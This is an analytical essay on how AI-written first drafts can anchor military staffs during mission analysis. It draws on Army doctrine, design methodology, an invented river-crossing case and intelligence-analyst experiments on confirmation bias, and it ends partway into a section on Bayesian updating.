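# Anchoring on AI-written problem statements, assumptions and enemy estimates in military mission analysis

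## Mission analysis and how an early draft can anchor it

Mission analysis is the step in military planning where a staff studies its orders and situation and writes down its mission, the obstacles to it, what it knows and what it must assume. The staff does this before anyone has proposed a plan. US staffs now sometimes have a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Gemini, write the first draft. People's later judgements tend to stay close to a first draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it matters more than usual here because nearly everything the staff does afterwards builds on mission analysis.

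### The second of seven steps

Army units with staffs use the military decision-making process to plan. The process starts with receipt of the mission and mission analysis, moves through the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and ends with the written order. A course of action is a possible way to carry out the mission. The staff normally develops several, plays each one against the enemy in a war-game (the "analysis" step), compares their scores and takes the result to the commander.

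The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, describes mission analysis as the step that identifies the problem the process as a whole solves. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced the field-manual chapters from which the handbook draws, but the process still has the same seven steps.

Headquarters that command more than one service use the joint planning process, which also has seven steps and puts mission analysis second, between planning initiation and course-of-action development. Supporting commands often plan at the same time as the command they support. When they do, according to *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial study guide from The Lightning Press, mission analysis continues until the operation ends, while the staffs repeat steps four to seven as new requirements arrive.

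Trainers at the Army's combat training centers told the Center for Army Lessons Learned that, in practice, units short of time often skip steps and typically finish much of their mission analysis when they are already supposed to be developing courses of action. These observations are not backed by counts, but they make it pretty obvious why a tired staff would want a model that can produce a complete draft in minutes.

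### One small mission

The handbook breaks mission analysis into eighteen sub-steps. An invented brigade can show the ones that matter here.

A division orders its 2nd Brigade to seize a crossing over the River Arden, in the sector around the town of Kell, by 0600 on 14 May, so that 3rd Brigade can attack north. The order also tells 2nd Brigade to pass 3rd Brigade through its lines, and it forbids artillery fire into Kell without the division's approval. A staff officer gives the order, the map and the latest intelligence reports to a model and asks for a full draft of the mission analysis.

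The draft begins with tasks. Specified tasks are those the higher headquarters wrote down, here seizing a crossing and passing 3rd Brigade through. Implied tasks are those the order leaves out but the mission requires, such as clearing mines from the approach road, keeping refugees off it, and holding the crossing against a counterattack until 3rd Brigade has crossed. Either kind of task is essential if the mission fails without it. The ban on artillery fire is a constraint, which is a restriction from higher headquarters that limits the commander's freedom of action.

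The staff next prepares the enemy estimate, its judgement of what the enemy can and will do. Staffs produce it through intelligence preparation (IPOE in current Army usage, formerly IPB), working from terrain, weather, enemy doctrine and reports. It must include at least the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. In the Kell draft, the enemy will most likely delay the brigade on the south bank and then withdraw over the town's road bridge. The most dangerous course is that the enemy sends an armored reserve back across that bridge before the brigade has dug in. The Center for Army Lessons Learned calls intelligence preparation arguably the most important part of the whole process, since the rest builds on it.

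Facts and planning assumptions come next. One fact is that the Kell bridge can carry tanks. Another is that an old ferry site with firm banks lies eight kilometers upstream. A planning assumption is a statement that the staff takes as true without proof. Doctrine requires it to be likely and to be necessary for planning to continue. The draft includes the assumption that the enemy will leave the bridge standing until its rear guard has crossed.

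A problem statement is a brief description of what stands between the present situation and the desired one. In the draft, the problem is that the brigade must reach the Kell bridge before the enemy reserve does, along a single road, without artillery fire into the town. The restated mission comes last and is the staff's own wording of who must do what, when, where and why. Here it is "2nd Brigade seizes the Kell bridge no later than 0600 on 14 May to allow 3rd Brigade to attack north."

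The division asked for *a crossing*, but this draft makes the brigade's mission about *the bridge*. An officer who checks the draft line by line will find nothing false in it. The ferry site is still in the list of facts, but it no longer affects the mission. A different draft from the same order might have described the problem as getting the division across a river while the enemy controls the only bridge, and concluded that the brigade needs more than one place to cross. Both readings are reasonable, but they differ in frame, which is what they count as part of the problem, what they leave out and how they relate the parts.

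The bridge assumption passes the doctrinal test of necessity only because the draft made the bridge the objective. A staff working from the two-crossings draft could plan without that assumption.

### What the later steps take from it

Each of these products has customers further down the line.

| Product | Where the staff uses it later | What follows from the Kell draft |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Matching forces to tasks; essential tasks go into the mission statement | Engineers and infantry go to one bridge |
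| Enemy estimate | Basis for friendly courses of action; the opponent in the war-game | The war-game enemy fights over a standing bridge |
| Planning assumptions | Information requirements; branch plans in case an assumption fails | The ferry site becomes a fallback |
| Problem statement | Starting point for developing courses of action | Each plan is a way of getting to the bridge quickly |
| Restated mission | Warning order to subordinate units | Battalions start their own planning for the bridge |
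| Evaluation criteria | Scoring plans against each other | Plans earn points for early arrival at the bridge |

Staffs send out the warning order immediately after the commander gives planning guidance so that subordinate units can plan in parallel. The order contains the approved mission statement, so the statement's wording reaches other headquarters before anyone has tested it against a plan. Changing the wording later means telling several battalions to start planning again.

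Mission analysis also starts the initial information collection plan, which sends reconnaissance to answer the staff's questions. If the questions are about the bridge, the patrols and drones will watch the bridge. The brigade will then learn a lot about the bridge's defenses and little about the river eight kilometers away. The frame will look better supported than it is because the staff collected evidence only around the bridge.

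This step also produces the criteria for comparing courses of action. The Center for Army Lessons Learned recommends setting them before any course of action exists, to remove a source of bias. This is sound, because a staff that already has a favorite plan can choose criteria that help it win. But the precaution protects only against attachment to a plan. If the staff has misunderstood the problem, criteria set early will reflect the same mistake. For example, when plans are scored on time to the bridge, one that splits the brigade between the bridge and the ferry site will lose, and the scoring will still look objective.

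Barton (2025), an Army major who teaches on the captains' course at Fort Benning, goes further in *MDMP & Risk*, arguing that the problem statement, the initial risk estimate and the evaluation criteria are almost the same thing in different formats, and that the same people should write all three together. In the worked example, an armor battalion must breach an obstacle and then set up a hasty defense before a counterattack that the staff expects within thirty minutes. Because that figure appears in the problem statement, the staff should also use it as the benchmark for scoring each plan.

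As advice against staff sections working in isolation this seems right, and it would probably produce more coherent plans. It also removes whatever independence the three products had. Suppose the counterattack really comes after fifteen minutes. A plan that needs twenty-five would satisfy the benchmark comfortably and fail on the ground, and none of the three documents would contradict the other two. (That is a deduction from the procedure. Barton reports no such failure.)

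Barton also remembers watching, as a junior officer, two commanders berate the staff because an executive officer had presented the problem statement as just another slide to click past. This is only an anecdote, but a product that staffs already regard as a formality is a natural one to give to a machine.

A 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base also shows how much depends on the preparation of the problem. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that an AI system built courses of action in under a minute and 97 percent of them were viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. However, the vendor had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before they were given to the software, so the trial measured speed and viability on a well-prepared problem. Viability meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available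 forces, so a viable plan could still address the wrong problem.

### Anchoring on a number and on a text

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that started from 10 and 45 percent in the group that started from 65. The gap between the estimates was a little over a third of the gap between the starting numbers (20/55 ≈ 0.36), even though those numbers had nothing to do with Africa. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

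Anchoring means that a judgement stays closer to a starting point than the evidence warrants. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people begin at the number and adjust too little. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that when people consider whether the anchor might be right, they think of reasons why it would be, and those reasons then come to mind most easily when they form their own answer. This second explanation applies more easily to documents. An officer who asks whether the Kell draft is correct will think about the bridge, the road to it and the enemy reserve, which are all relevant but don't prompt the officer to consider options upstream.

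Anchoring is harder to measure with a text than with a number. An experimenter can say how far a numerical estimate moved, but problem statements have no such scale. A staff can rewrite every sentence of a draft and keep its frame, or keep most of the sentences and overturn the frame by adding one clause. When a text anchors its readers, the part they keep is mostly its selection of which actors appear, which obstacle comes first and what is left out, and counting changed words would miss that.

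A clean test would copy the wheel experiment by giving one staff the bridge draft and another the two-crossings draft, with the same order, map and reports, and letting both revise as much as they like. If the finished products still differed systematically in the direction of the drafts, the drafts must have caused the difference, because the evidence was identical. A resemblance between one staff's draft and its final product is much weaker evidence of anchoring, since the draft may have been good.

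The wheel also carried no information, so any influence it had was a mistake. A draft from a model that has processed the division's order does deserve some weight, but it is hard to say how much.

### Two things that look like anchoring

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in the 1990s among pilots with automated cockpits. An example at Kell would be the model giving the wrong load limit for the bridge and nobody checking the map, where the correct limit is printed.

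A staff can check every claim in a draft and still be anchored by it. It might correct the load limit in the Kell draft, add a minefield, argue about the enemy reserve for an hour, and still end up with a plan for the bridge. The executive officer's first whiteboard sketch or last year's plan can anchor a staff just as well as an AI draft. Checking each claim against its source is a good defense against automation bias, but it does little against anchoring on a frame whose individual claims are all true.

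Justified reliance can look the same as both from outside. If the ferry site floods every May, the bridge is the only crossing, and a staff loses nothing by keeping the model's wording. Accepting a competent draft with light checks may also be reasonable when the order is due in two hours and the mission is routine. The difference from anchoring is whether the staff would have come to the same problem if it had started from a different draft of similar quality or from a blank page. This can almost never be observed in a real headquarters, and participants' own impressions are weak evidence because people generally can't tell when an anchor is influencing them.

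As a partial safeguard, doctrine calls for the commander to analyze the mission separately while the staff does the same, and to use that analysis as a frame of reference for judging the staff's work. The safeguard depends on the two analyses being independent. If the commander reads the model's draft first, or asks the same model, agreement between the two analyses gives little more assurance than a single analysis would.

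### Why rival plans do not expose it

The planning process gives people some ways to notice when a staff has anchored on a proposed *plan*. The staff must develop courses of action that differ significantly from one another, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns against the habit of building one good plan and several throwaways. A commander who sees only one serious option can send the staff back to develop real alternatives.

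An anchored problem gives no such signal. The Kell staff might produce three plans in good faith. In the first, the brigade drives up the main road at night. In the second, infantry infiltrate the town from the west and take the bridge on foot. In the third, a battalion lands by helicopter on the far bank. The plans use different forces and run different risks, enough for a lively argument in the briefing, but all three depend on the bridge still standing when the brigade arrives.

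None of the later checks is designed to catch a mistake made in mission analysis. Under doctrine, a staff checks that each course of action is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. "Suitable" comes closest to asking whether the plan addresses the right problem, but it means suitable to the commander's intent and planning guidance, which are also outputs of mission analysis. The war-game uses enemy courses of action from the enemy estimate, and the comparison uses criteria that were already set. A staff can therefore do every remaining step conscientiously and give good reasons for its choice, even though all three courses of action rest on the same mistake.

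The staff may still catch the mistake. Staffs are supposed to replace assumptions with facts as soon as they can, and to prepare a branch plan for a key assumption that may fail, so the Kell brigade would have a plan ready if the bridge went down. Army design methodology, which some staffs use before detailed planning, is partly meant to make them question the problem they were given. But a branch plan gets only the forces the main plan leaves over. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also notes that an unstated assumption may prove more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong, and a fluent draft with a tidy list of assumptions can easily make the list seem complete.

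### What US staffs had by late 2026

GenAI.mil is the general portal to commercial AI models at the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, Lopez quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's launch message to the workforce: "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day." The department expects ChatGPT to support document-heavy, unclassified work, including planning.

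Officials have given conflicting counts of GenAI.mil users. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's figures that 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel had used the portal and roughly 500,000 were using generative AI almost every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published within a day or so of Harper's article, attributes the higher figure to another official. Neither count distinguishes brigade staff drafting a problem statement from someone editing an email. The portal also handles only unclassified material, which excludes most real operation orders, though the official Harper quotes said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

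Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system built on Palantir's software, is closer to operations. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, supports it. Newsroom America reports that the office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October.

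Agent Network, which the Department of War announced in June 2026, goes furthest toward planning. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. It does not select or strike targets by itself, and the department says commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, adds that the department wants the agents to support operational planning as well as targeting. The department's announcement does not mention a problem statement or a list of assumptions between the intelligence and the options. Any set of options presupposes some view of the problem, so a commander who receives only the options would have to infer that view from them.

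Richards and Arrington propose using models even earlier, starting with the running estimate. This is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of its own field, such as logistics or fires. Staff officers collect their running estimates when a new mission arrives, before mission analysis begins, so a headquarters that took this advice would already have model-written text when the order came in.

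## Why Army design methodology puts problem framing before planning

The Army worried about staffs accepting the wrong problem long before they had language models. It added Army design methodology to its doctrine in 2010 to address this existing concern. Staffs use the method to study an unfamiliar situation and work out what the problem is before they begin detailed planning.

Loffert argued in *Mission Analysis*, a 2001-02 monograph from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, that doctrine did not adequately explain how to frame a problem. Interviews with former commanders and observations from the training centers suggested that mission analysis briefings often told the commander nothing new. The commander had already made a private estimate, changed it little after the briefing, and then issued guidance. Loffert wanted staffs to learn how their commander takes in information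 and to supply what the commander needs to recognize a familiar pattern. That would probably improve briefings, but the commander's first reading of the situation would still guide the planning. The staff and commander use design methodology to challenge that first reading.

### Wicked problems and the road to Army doctrine

The central idea came from city planning. In their 1973 paper "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning", Berkeley professors Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called certain social problems "wicked", meaning extremely hard to pin down. One of their examples was poverty. A planner who blames weak regional economies will collect figures on industry and propose investment, while one who blames a lack of skills will collect figures on schools and propose training. Neither can gather all the information before looking for a solution, because the choice of what to gather depends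 on an idea of the cause, which already points to a solution. A chess problem, by contrast, is fully stated before anyone starts to solve it.

Israeli officers turned related ideas into a military method. Vego's *A Case Against Systemic Operational Design* (2009) traces the theory to the mid-1990s, when the Israeli chief of defense staff set up the Operational Theory Research Institute. Brigadier Generals Shimon Naveh and Dov Tamari founded the institute and directed it together until spring 2006. The abstract of Small Wars Journal's *CSI Interview* (2008) describes Naveh as the man most associated, "often controversially so", with a major intellectual change in the Israeli military.

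Their method, systemic operational design, treats a conflict as a system of people and institutions that react to one another. Planners look for the tensions that hold the system in its present state, then hypothesize how military action might shift it. *Design Doctrine In Military Planning* (Dufresne, 2018), a critical history by a Marine major at the Naval War College, describes two features that the American versions later dropped. The theory has no fixed end state, only better and worse futures. Its strictest followers also see no need to compare courses of action, because they expect the right decision to follow from a good enough understanding of the problem. If that understanding is wrong, the rest of the method is unlikely to reveal the error.

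The Army tested these ideas in its annual Unified Quest war games between 2005 and 2007, which led to an experimental pamphlet, *Commander's Appreciation and Campaign Design* (2008). The pamphlet starts from the premise that traditional planning implicitly assumes higher headquarters has already framed the problem. That assumption suited the Cold War, when a brigade commander in West Germany would have received a structured problem from division. It no longer held when Colonel Sean MacFarland's brigade moved to Ramadi, in western Iraq, in June 2006 with the guidance "Fix Ramadi, but don't destroy it. Don't do a Fallujah."

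The pamphlet sorts problems by how far professionals agree about them. A tank gunnery problem has one correct solution. Officers planning a battalion's defense will agree on what the problem is but argue about how to solve it. Faced with an insurgency, they may disagree about what the problem is, how to solve it and whether it can be solved, so they have to settle on a starting hypothesis.

This gave the U.S. Army a rule for when to begin with the problem instead of the mission. A commander should do so if professionals cannot agree on a solution, if the assigned mission does not fit the problem, or if higher headquarters has given no clear guidance. Otherwise, the commander should start with ordinary mission analysis. But checking the second condition already requires someone to examine the problem.

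The pamphlet also changed the order of work. Problem framing ended with the commander asking a superior to approve both the problem statement and the mission statement. Mission analysis came after that and no longer produced a restated mission. Under this order, the brigade at Kell in the previous section's invented case would have had to ask the division to approve narrowing "a crossing" to "the bridge".

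Design became U.S. Army doctrine in 2010, when a new edition of field manual FM 5-0, *The Operations Process*, gave it its own chapter. That chapter drops the formal approval of the problem statement and relies on dialogue between the two commanders. In 2015 the Army published a separate manual on the method, ATP 5-0.1.

### The method in one valley

The 2010 chapter uses the invasion of Iraq to illustrate the need for design. In March 2003 the Army ordered three division commanders to defeat the Iraqi army and seize key cities, a task they had trained for. Soon afterwards the commanders received instructions to "establish a safe and secure environment" in Baghdad and two provinces, and they had to work out what that meant before they could plan how to do it.

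Suppose a brigade receives the same instruction for the fictional Sarn valley. Attacks on convoys and government offices have tripled in a year. The main irrigation canal broke down fourteen months ago, and half the farms are idle. The district police take money from drivers at checkpoints. The insurgents pay their fighters and run a court that settles land disputes.

The staff begins by framing the environment. It writes a narrative and draws a diagram of the people and groups that matter, with their history, their present situation and what they want. For each, it considers tendencies (how the group will probably behave if nobody intervenes) and potential (what its relationships with others could become). It also compares the new order with earlier guidance and describes the conditions the commander wants at the end. In the Sarn valley, somebody should ask at this point whether "secure"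 includes security from the police. If it does, the brigade should raise this with the division, which probably counts the police as partners.

When the staff then frames the problem, the U.S. Army's 2010 manual directs it to look for root causes and tensions, which are points of friction between the groups. The problem statement then describes what must change, and how to change it before the adversary changes conditions in its favor.

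The 2008 pamphlet mentions in passing that planners who blame an insurgency on a failed regional economy will reach a different solution from planners who blame it on poor governance. The example below shows how the two solutions could differ in the Sarn valley.

| | Failed economy | Poor governance |
|---|---|---|
| What sustains the insurgency | Idle farm workers take insurgent pay | Residents rely on the insurgents for protection and justice |
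| Problem statement | The farms cannot rehire the valley's young men before the insurgents recruit them | The district government drives residents to the insurgents faster than the brigade can protect them |
| Restated mission | The brigade secures the canal and market road by 1 March so that farms can plant | The brigade takes over the police checkpoints and protects a provincial court by 1 March so that residents have a lawful alternative |
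| Information the staff will seek | Wages, crop prices, canal repairs | Bribes, complaints, use of the insurgent court |
| Evidence against the frame | The canal runs for a season, farms rehire, and attacks do not fall | Extortion stops, the new court opens, and residents still prefer the insurgents' court |

Both frames fit every fact in the order and the reports, and both may be partly true. But the choice matters, because a brigade working on the economy would probably send repair money through the district government. If that government is causing the trouble, the brigade would be funding it.

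The staff then develops an operational approach, a broad description of the actions that should bring about the desired conditions. It often draws these actions as lines of effort, each linking a series of tasks to a goal, and adds a first estimate of resources and risks. Detailed planning then starts from the problem statement, the commander's initial intent and planning guidance, and a narrative of the mission. In practice, the staff moves back and forth between these steps. An officer sketching a line of effort for the canal may realize that nobody knows who owns the water, and return to the diagram of groups.

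Reframing means replacing the frame when it no longer fits. The 2010 manual lists three occasions for it: a major event, a scheduled review that reveals a problem, and an assessment that casts doubt on the staff's understanding. The U.S. Army also warned that organizations readily rethink after failure but tend not to after success. Suppose attacks in the valley drop in December, just after the canal reopens. The staff will be tempted to credit the canal, although fighters may have gone home for the winter.

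Ordinary assessment can miss this kind of error. A brigade can become very efficient at repairing canals without finding out whether the canal was the problem. In the 2008 pamphlet, the U.S. Army distinguished three kinds of learning: how to carry out a course of action, whether to adopt another one, and whether the problem frame itself needs changing. It judged that existing doctrine dealt adequately with only the first two.

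### What the Marine Corps did, and what the Army kept

The Marine Corps instead renamed the first step of its planning process "problem framing". Dufresne describes this step as combining conventional mission analysis by the staff with a commander-led discussion of the situation and the problem. The two run in parallel, and one briefing covers the results of both before anyone develops courses of action.

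In the Army, design is a separate activity that can come before mission analysis. This lets the staff question the order before listing tasks from it, but a hurried headquarters can leave design out altogether. The Marine arrangement is harder to skip, but the discussion has to share time with task lists and intelligence products, which are easier to finish and brief. A staff could spend nearly all of the problem framing step on mission analysis.

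The Army has kept the method but folded it into its general planning doctrine. Stenson (2022), in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, reported that FM 5-0 drew on ATP 5-0.1 that year to become a "one-stop shop" for planners. Staffs still frame the environment, frame problems and develop an operational approach, and the commander may still reframe during execution, according to *Army Design Methodology (ADM)*, The Lightning Press' digest of ADP 5-0, the Army's publication on the principles of the operations process.

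In that digest, the commander considers reframing if the environment changes significantly, or if the approach is no longer feasible and acceptable within the higher commander's intent. This is a reasonable check on the approach but a weaker check on the order, because an approach can fit the higher commander's intent even when that intent rests on a mistaken view of the problem.

Design is also optional. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists it alongside the military decision-making process and troop leading procedures, the shorter method for small units without staffs. Leaders choose which methods to combine based on the problem's scope and familiarity, the time available and whether they have a staff.

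### The case against design

The jargon damaged the method's reputation. Dufresne quotes an account of Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon in which units received orders to "render the enemy incoherent" or make the enemy feel "chased down". Many officers could not tell what such orders required. Cardon and Leonard concede much of this in *Unleashing Design*, a 2010 U.S. Army article. They say systemic operational design proved too complicated and too dependent on staffs for most commanders, and they present the Army's version as a relatively simple method for any level of command.

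Simplified versions of Naveh's method drew the opposite complaint. The abstract of *Self Disruption*, an article by a supporter of the original, compares many later versions to a message garbled in a game of telephone. Dufresne objects that the Army turned a theory about unpredictable systems into three repeatable steps, then had staffs draw lines of effort from the present to a fixed end state, as if cause and effect were simple. General Martin Dempsey had tried to prevent this in the foreword to the 2010 manual, insisting that design is "neither a process nor a checklist". But the manual also contains a list of required products, which a staff with a briefing due the next day will look for.

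Dufresne retells the case of the 5th Squadron, 7th Cavalry, which deployed to Europe in 2016 with a very broad mission that included training, regional stability and strengthening the NATO alliance. Only three of its officers, including the commander, had design training. The commander worked out the operational approach before the squadron had done any framing, yet the finished product still included graphics of the environment and the lines of effort that doctrine called for. The original case study credited the method with contributing to the squadron's success, but Dufresne's reading is more persuasive on the narrow point that the commander supplied the answers the staff was supposed to find.

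Critics also object to the time problem framing takes. Dufresne argues that when the obstacle is simply an enemy force, the problem is obvious and framing repeats work that intelligence preparation already does. In the paper's fictional example, an armored brigade must seize river crossings, and the resulting problem statement mostly describes the terrain and the enemy's weapons.

Dufresne is probably right that such a brigade doesn't need a full study of the social system around it, but that doesn't make its problem obvious. At Kell the enemy was also the visible obstacle, yet the draft narrowed the problem from any crossing to one particular bridge. The staff could have caught this in a few minutes by checking the draft against the division's wording and a map, without diagramming actors and tensions. The Army's advice to fit the method to the time and the problem allows for such a short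 check, but it also gives a busy staff an excuse to skip it.

A more awkward objection concerns authority. If division, brigade and battalion each frame the same situation, they may arrive at three different problems, and staffs may identify problems they have no power to solve. The Army answered in 2010 that commanders cannot arbitrarily disregard instructions, and that a commander who finds the guidance unclear or its goals unachievable should raise this with the higher commander and offer recommendations. This depends on the higher commander having the time and patience to listen.

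There is little evidence for or against the method. The 2010 manual says that the three division commanders in Iraq "used design intuitively", but it does not compare staffs that used the method with those that did not. Dufresne objects to similar claims about General Mattis in Iraq and General Ridgway in Korea, arguing that they did ordinary mission analysis and that writers credited design because the generals succeeded. This objection applies equally to the manual's example. But Dufresne's main evidence about lower headquarters is three vignettes. The best reason for the method is still Rittel and Webber's argument that stating a problem narrows the possible solutions before anyone has compared them.

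### Three tests for a staff's framing

The doctrine is specific enough to provide three questions about any staff's work, whether or not the staff claims to have used design.

1. Did the staff question the guidance it received? In 2010 the U.S. Army warned that well-intentioned guidance, issued without detailed study, may lead to an untenable solution. A staff passes if it can name a part of the order that it checked against the situation and say what it concluded. It may conclude that the order is right. Rewriting the order in cleaner language doesn't count.

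2. Did it consider more than one frame? The U.S. Army defined framing in 2008 as examining the assigned problem from multiple perspectives, and wanted junior officers to be free to contradict senior ones. It did not require a rival frame in writing, so this test is somewhat stricter than the doctrine. A staff passes if it seriously considered a second problem statement that fits the same facts and would lead to a different mission. Three ways of reaching the Kell bridge would fail.

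3. Did it state what would trigger reframing? The 2008 pamphlet made this one of the tasks of campaign design. A staff passes if it names something observable that would count against its frame, and someone is responsible for looking.

A staff can pass all of these tests and still be anchored, for example by inventing a weak second frame just to reject it. It can also fail them and still have identified the right problem through luck or experience. The tests are practical, though, because an observer can often apply them to an account of an exercise.

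### How a model's draft could pass as design

The Army wrote the 2008, 2010 and 2015 publications before staffs had language models, so what follows is an inference from the procedure.

Suppose the Sarn valley staff gives a model the order, the intelligence summaries and the 2010 chapter, and asks for the design products. The model might return a short history of the valley, a table of groups and their tendencies, a list of tensions and this problem statement: "Economic collapse allows insurgents to recruit idle workers faster than the district government can restore services. The brigade must help the government reopen the canal and market road before the spring recruiting season."

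This problem statement is good by the manual's standards, and most staffs would be glad to have written it. It contains every element listed in the chapter: it identifies a tension, describes a change from present to desired conditions, sets the brigade in a race with an adversary and takes account of time and place.

The draft problem statement also treats the district government as the brigade's partner, an assumption it took from the order and carried into the solution. If the police are driving people to the insurgents, the brigade needs to raise this with the division, but nothing in the statement would prompt anyone to do so. A model can list doubts about an order if asked, but only a commander can take them to the higher commander and get the order changed.

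The loss is greater with the second test. When a group frames a problem from a blank page, the intelligence officer may blame the police while the logistics officer blames the canal, and they have to argue it out before there is any sentence to approve. A group that starts with a finished paragraph is more likely to edit it. The intelligence officer might get "and improve police conduct" added at the end, which satisfies everyone but leaves the frame unchanged. The staff could ask the model for rival frames, as some planners have done, but a prompt for "a problem statement" asks for only one.

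A trigger for reframing is the easiest of the three to fake. "The command will reassess if conditions change significantly" is close to the language of doctrine, but it is so vague that no event could show that the staff should have reframed and didn't. A more specific trigger would be "If the canal runs until June, the farms rehire and attacks have not fallen by a third, we have the wrong problem." A model could write that sentence too, but somebody on the staff would still have to choose the threshold, count the attacks and be willing to tell the commander in June if the staff had the wrong problem.

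A better prompt could therefore produce all three items on paper: a challenge to the order, a second frame and a dated trigger. The tests would then have to measure what people did with them. The squadron in Europe produced a complete set of design products without an AI model, around an answer its commander already had. A staff with a model could produce the same set in minutes, and a reviewer who saw only the slides could not tell whether anyone had called the division.

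## How early enemy estimates hold: analyst experiments and Israel in 1973

Military staffs anchored on early answers long before language models could supply them. Within mission analysis, the best evidence comes from enemy estimates. Psychologists have tested Army intelligence analysts on these estimates, and after the surprise attack of October 1973, an Israeli commission examined a national estimate that had failed. In both cases, people had contrary reports and gave them too little weight.

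### Three routes for an attack

In the late 1980s the psychologist Martin Tolcott and colleagues ran a series of experiments with analysts at the Army Intelligence Center and School. *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989) reports the main one. The analysts received a realistic battlefield scenario in which the enemy could attack along any of three routes. Working in pairs, they formed their own first hypothesis about which route was most likely and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The pairs did not all choose the same route.

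Intelligence updates then arrived in three rounds of 15 items each (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*). In each round, three items supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. The pairs gave a new estimate after every round. At the end, they rated how far each of the 45 items contradicted or supported the route they now favored, on a scale from −2 to +2.

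Nine items therefore pointed to each of the two main routes. Confidence was generally high and tended to rise anyway, whichever route a pair had started with. Analysts usually recognized contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones, a pattern psychologists call confirmation bias. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate enemy deception.

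The rising confidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because with three routes, reports that support two of them also count against the third. Suppose a pair starts with 50 percent on its favorite, 30 on the rival and 20 on the outsider, and each supporting report doubles the odds of its own route against both of the others. After one balanced round, a perfect reasoner would put 61 percent on the favorite, 36 on the rival and 3 on the outsider. A pair that started with the favorite and the rival swapped would also gain eleven points on its own favorite, and neither pair would have made a mistake. But a second balanced round would add less than two points, and none of this would justify treating contrary reports as weaker than supporting ones.

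The unequal weighting is therefore the more important finding. But the analysts rated the items only after the last round, when they had already committed themselves on paper several times, so some of the discounting may have been justification after the fact. In a later summary paper in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992), Tolcott describes an "overwhelming tendency" to treat new information as confirmation but doesn't give the size of the effect.

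The experiment also differs from the wheel of fortune study, where chance set the starting number, because these analysts were defending their own judgement. They might have held less firmly to an estimate somebody else had drafted, or more firmly if it carried a senior officer's name.

In follow-up experiments, Tolcott's team found that the bias shrank after a brief orientation on biases in judgement, and also with displays that made the uncertainty about enemy unit locations explicit. In another experiment, analysts who could choose which items to get information about were more likely to attend to contrary evidence than analysts who received everything. This is weak support for having the officers who judge the enemy estimate also write the questions for reconnaissance.

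### The battleship replication

Cheikes and colleagues, including Lehner from the original team, set out to repeat the result with a harder problem. They recruited 24 employees of a large research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts for a median of 9.5 years.

Participants assessed what caused the explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa* in April 1989. Nobody has conclusively established the cause, so the researchers could find real evidence for each of three explanations: the crew rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction produced a spark, or a sailor planted an incendiary device. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch.

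The researchers deliberately ordered the evidence so that the first two batches favored ramming and sabotage, and all the evidence against any explanation came in the last two. By their assessment, friction was the best-supported explanation at the end. Participants who worked without a special procedure still gave ramming more points than friction, with final averages of 43 and 29. The researchers considered this only weak evidence of anchoring, because participants disagreed with them about how much each item of evidence should count and individual answers varied a lot.

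The researchers found stronger evidence of unequal weighting. The more confident people were in an explanation, the more support they tended to see for it in the next batch of evidence, with an overall correlation of 0.31. Only 14 of 984 ratings reversed the direction the researchers had assigned to an item. People instead adjusted the strength, for example giving an item +2 where someone who favored another explanation gave it +1. The Army analysts had done something similar.

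Experience helped, with a correlation of 0.23 among former analysts and 0.47 among the others, although with twelve people in each group the difference only just reached statistical significance. Some of the correlation may also reflect knowledge rather than bias. A participant who knows about naval guns could have good reasons both to suspect the ramming early and to find later evidence of it convincing.

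Half of the participants used analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure that intelligence agencies recommend against this bias. The analyst scores every item of evidence against every hypothesis in a table and concentrates on the items that contradict each hypothesis. Among people without analyst experience, those who used the table showed a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.77 for those who didn't. Among the former analysts, it made no detectable difference. These subgroups had only five or seven people each, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a staff shouldn't assume that filling in a table will stop its intelligence officer from holding on to an early estimate.

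### What a starting figure does to the arithmetic

A bad starting figure can mislead a staff even if everyone weighs the later evidence perfectly. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, makes it possible to see by how much. With two possibilities, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the first possibility is true ÷ chance of the report if the second is true)

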